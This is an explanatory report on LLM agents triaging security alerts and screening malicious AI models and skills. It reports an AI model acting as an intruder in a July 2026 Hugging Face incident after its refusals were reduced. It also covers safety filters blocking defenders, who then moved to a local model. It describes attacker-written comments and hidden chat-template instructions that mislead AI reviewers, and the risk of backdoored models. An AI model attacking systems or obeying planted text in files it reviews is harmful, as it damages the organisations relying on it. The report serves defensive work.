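Xiong and Zhang also tested 50 warnings about C and C++ code. Developers had fixed the flaws in this code after the model's training ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The best agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms, but also one of the 28 real flaws. When the researchers put the files the agent had opened into a single prompt, the same model dismissed only eight of the false alarms. Most of the benefit therefore came from investigating step by step, not from having more text to read.

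DeepSeek performed worse with tools. In 145 of the Java test cases, it correctly dismissed a warning when given a single prompt but reported a flaw when it worked as an agent. As an agent, it had switched from checking the warning to looking for other problems, such as error messages that revealed too much.

Tsegai and colleagues found a more dangerous error in which agents treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One common method, ReAct, dismissed 99% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. The equivalent in triage of AI components would be to clear a model because a test run recorded nothing, when the payload failed to run only because the test machine lacked a package it needed.

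Asking an agent to review its own answer introduced more errors than it corrected. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues therefore designed AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and commits to a written verdict, and another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A judge then decides or orders another round of searches, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong.

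AIDA's miss rate would probably be higher than 3% on other networks. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, which came from a single attack scenario. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, which is better than AIDA. Nobody could have known in advance which rules to choose, but the filter's result shows that the test included little variety.

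### How 3,983 findings became 82

AgenticVM, built by Arifin and colleagues, achieved the most striking reduction in findings, but its language model contributed little to it. Merging duplicates across three scanners' reports cut 3,983 findings to 155 distinct CVEs, and a fixed rule then kept the 82 with a CVSS score of at least 7.0. The language model mainly parsed irregular scanner output and wrote advice on repairs.

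Merging duplicates is useful and fairly safe. The cut-off is riskier because nobody checked whether any of the 73 CVEs below it were serious, although Arifin and colleagues state that the reduction did not compromise "risk visibility". On another application, the system's triage decisions were correct only about 30% of the time.

Merging can also cause errors if the reviewer has to give one verdict for a whole group. Burp Suite had combined the 91 findings in the study by Sun and colleagues into about 30 alerts, and all 21 false findings shared alerts with real ones. The best setups removed nine false findings and lost 25 real ones when judging whole alerts, but removed ten and lost 16 when judging each finding separately. The sample is too small to establish how large the benefit is, but a single verdict on an alert that mixes real and false findings must be wrong for some of them. A team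 can merge exact copies of a model file by hash, but it should not clear a whole repository because most of its files are harmless.

### Would the results carry over to AI components?

In Ali and Case's test, four static scanners flagged 565 Hugging Face models, of which eight were malicious. If Xiong and Zhang's best agent kept its error rates on these models, it would still flag about 36 harmless models and six malicious ones. One flag in seven would be right, instead of one in 70, but the agent would have cleared two malicious models.

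There is little evidence that the rates carry over. The closest results come from scanners that include a language model, such as DITTO, whose recall depended heavily on which model it used. Many agent skills resemble the categories in which Xiong and Zhang's agent did badly, because whether an instruction is harmful depends more on context and policy than on how data flows through a program.

### Seventeen thousand events in July 2026

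Hugging Face used language models both to detect the July intrusion, which began with a malicious dataset, and to investigate it. According to Hugging Face, a language model sorts its security records to separate real signals from routine noise, and the connection between several signals revealed the attack. noze, citing the later timeline, reports that while the attack was under way, nobody had raised the alerts' priority or connected them as they should have. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. The intruder was active over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

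Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security. The intruder had split and encrypted many of its commands. Language-model agents deciphered most of these, reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. That is plausible given the number of records, but there is no error rate from this case to compare with those from the experiments.

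Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands and exploit code. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that "the guardrails couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking", according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

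The intruder had no such trouble, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Such programmes let a provider use identity to distinguish defenders from attackers, since both can submit identical text. But a company that isn't already a member may have to wait for admission during an attack.

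SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing a commercial model on real malicious material before an emergency and keeping a local model in reserve. The security team would have to vet the local model like any other download, because a backdoored model could approve whatever its maker wanted.

### When the attacker writes the evidence

Even a reliable reviewer has to read material that an attacker may have written. According to the SANS Institute, Hugging Face's records during the July investigation were full of the intruder's monologues and test code that looked like hidden malware. The intruder may not have meant to confuse anyone, but the publisher of a malicious component has a strong reason to mislead the reviewer, and can put false explanations or direct instructions to the reviewer in comments, file names, documentation or the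 text of a skill.

One of Xiong and Zhang's successful cases shows how text in a component could mislead the reviewer. To clear a warning, the agent opened a second file, whose author had labelled a function as a safe source of data. The label was true, and the agent also confirmed that the function returned a fixed word. In a malicious component, the attacker would write the label and could make it false. None of the four experiments was designed to test text meant to mislead the reviewer, so their error rates may understate the errors on malicious components.

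The best available evidence comes from a related attack. Fogel and colleagues hid instructions in chat templates and got two models to carry out the attacker's task in most trials. A reviewer should be easier to protect because it never needs to follow any of the text it examines. By contrast, the hidden instructions in that attack carried the operator's authority, and an agent that uses a skill has to follow some of the skill's text. However, current models process their instructions and the file under review in the same stream of text, so there is no guarantee that they will keep the two apart.

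Isolation limits what a manipulated reviewer can do, though it doesn't prevent a wrong verdict. The reviewer needs permission to read the component, but not passwords, internet access or the ability to change the approved list. Removing internet access may not reduce accuracy much. In a 50-case comparison, Xiong and Zhang's agent cleared 43 false alarms without a web browser and 41 with one.

A fixed output format prevents the reviewer from passing hostile text on to the next program. For example, the reviewer might have to choose "malicious", "harmless" or "unsure" and cite the line that contains its evidence. Ordinary software can then confirm that the line exists. AgenticVM uses checks of this kind to catch incomplete records. However, a model misled by false text can still return "harmless" in the correct format.

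Deterministic checks are a stronger defence because an attacker can't change their result with persuasive text. If a pickle calls a function that runs shell commands, a fixed rule can block it regardless of the language model's output. The rule should cover only functions with no plausible use in a model file, since blocking `getattr`, for example, would bring back the false alarms that the language model was supposed to remove.

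A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. The five existing methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested all used the same model, and they missed 54% of attacks on average. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed at most ten of the same attacks, but all five missed 26. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks but also raised 143 false alarms. For a suspicious skill, a team could use a different model as the second reviewer and show it only the system calls from a test run, so that it never reads the author's prose.

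The person who reports a finding can mislead a reviewer too. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, warns that anyone can now use AI to produce convincing but invalid vulnerability reports. It suggests that maintainers first ask a language model which of their security assumptions the reported flaw would break, then reproduce the attack in full. The attack must work on the real program, because models sometimes write an exploit for their own imitation of it.

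### Block, clear or ask a person

Whether software should act alone depends on the cost of each error. If a component has probability p of being malicious, clearing it has an expected cost of p times the damage it could do. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the loss from doing without a harmless component. Asking a person has a fixed cost if the person is always right. The next table assumes damage of $400,000 and a review cost of $150. These numbers and the costs of a wrong block are invented.

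| Component | Cost of a wrong block | Clear automatically | Ask a person | Block automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several new image models | $100 | Below 0.025% | Never | Above 0.025% |
| A loader in the production server | $20,000 | Below 0.04% | 0.04% to 99.25% | Above 99.25% |

The case for automatic blocking is very strong when the shop can easily replace a new model. About 1.4% of the models flagged in Ali and Case's test were malicious, far above the threshold, so the shop can reject any flagged candidate without paying for a review by a person or a language model. A hub also has reason to act quickly, because a malicious model can be downloaded over a hundred times in its first hour.

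Human sign-off is more valuable for components already in use, because wrongly blocking the loader would stop the assistant, and an attacker might trigger a false alarm to cause this. Arifin and colleagues require human approval for changes that could affect production. Nie and colleagues conclude from their survey that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

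Automatic clearing is the hardest to justify. Suppose a finding about the loader starts with the same 1.4% chance of being real, and an agent with Xiong and Zhang's error rates dismisses it. The chance falls to about 0.34%, but the expected loss is still over $1,300, so the $150 review is worth paying for. With AIDA's much lower miss rate, the expected loss would be about $180, still slightly more than the cost of the review.

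The shop can limit the harm from a wrong block by first isolating a suspect component, which it can undo, and leaving permanent removal to a person. It should also regularly add known malicious files and skills to the agent's queue, on an isolated machine, and count how many the agent clears. This would measure the agent's miss rate on the kinds of component the shop actually uses, though only for known attacks. Checking a random sample of dismissed findings would be less informative, because so few of them are likely to be malicious.
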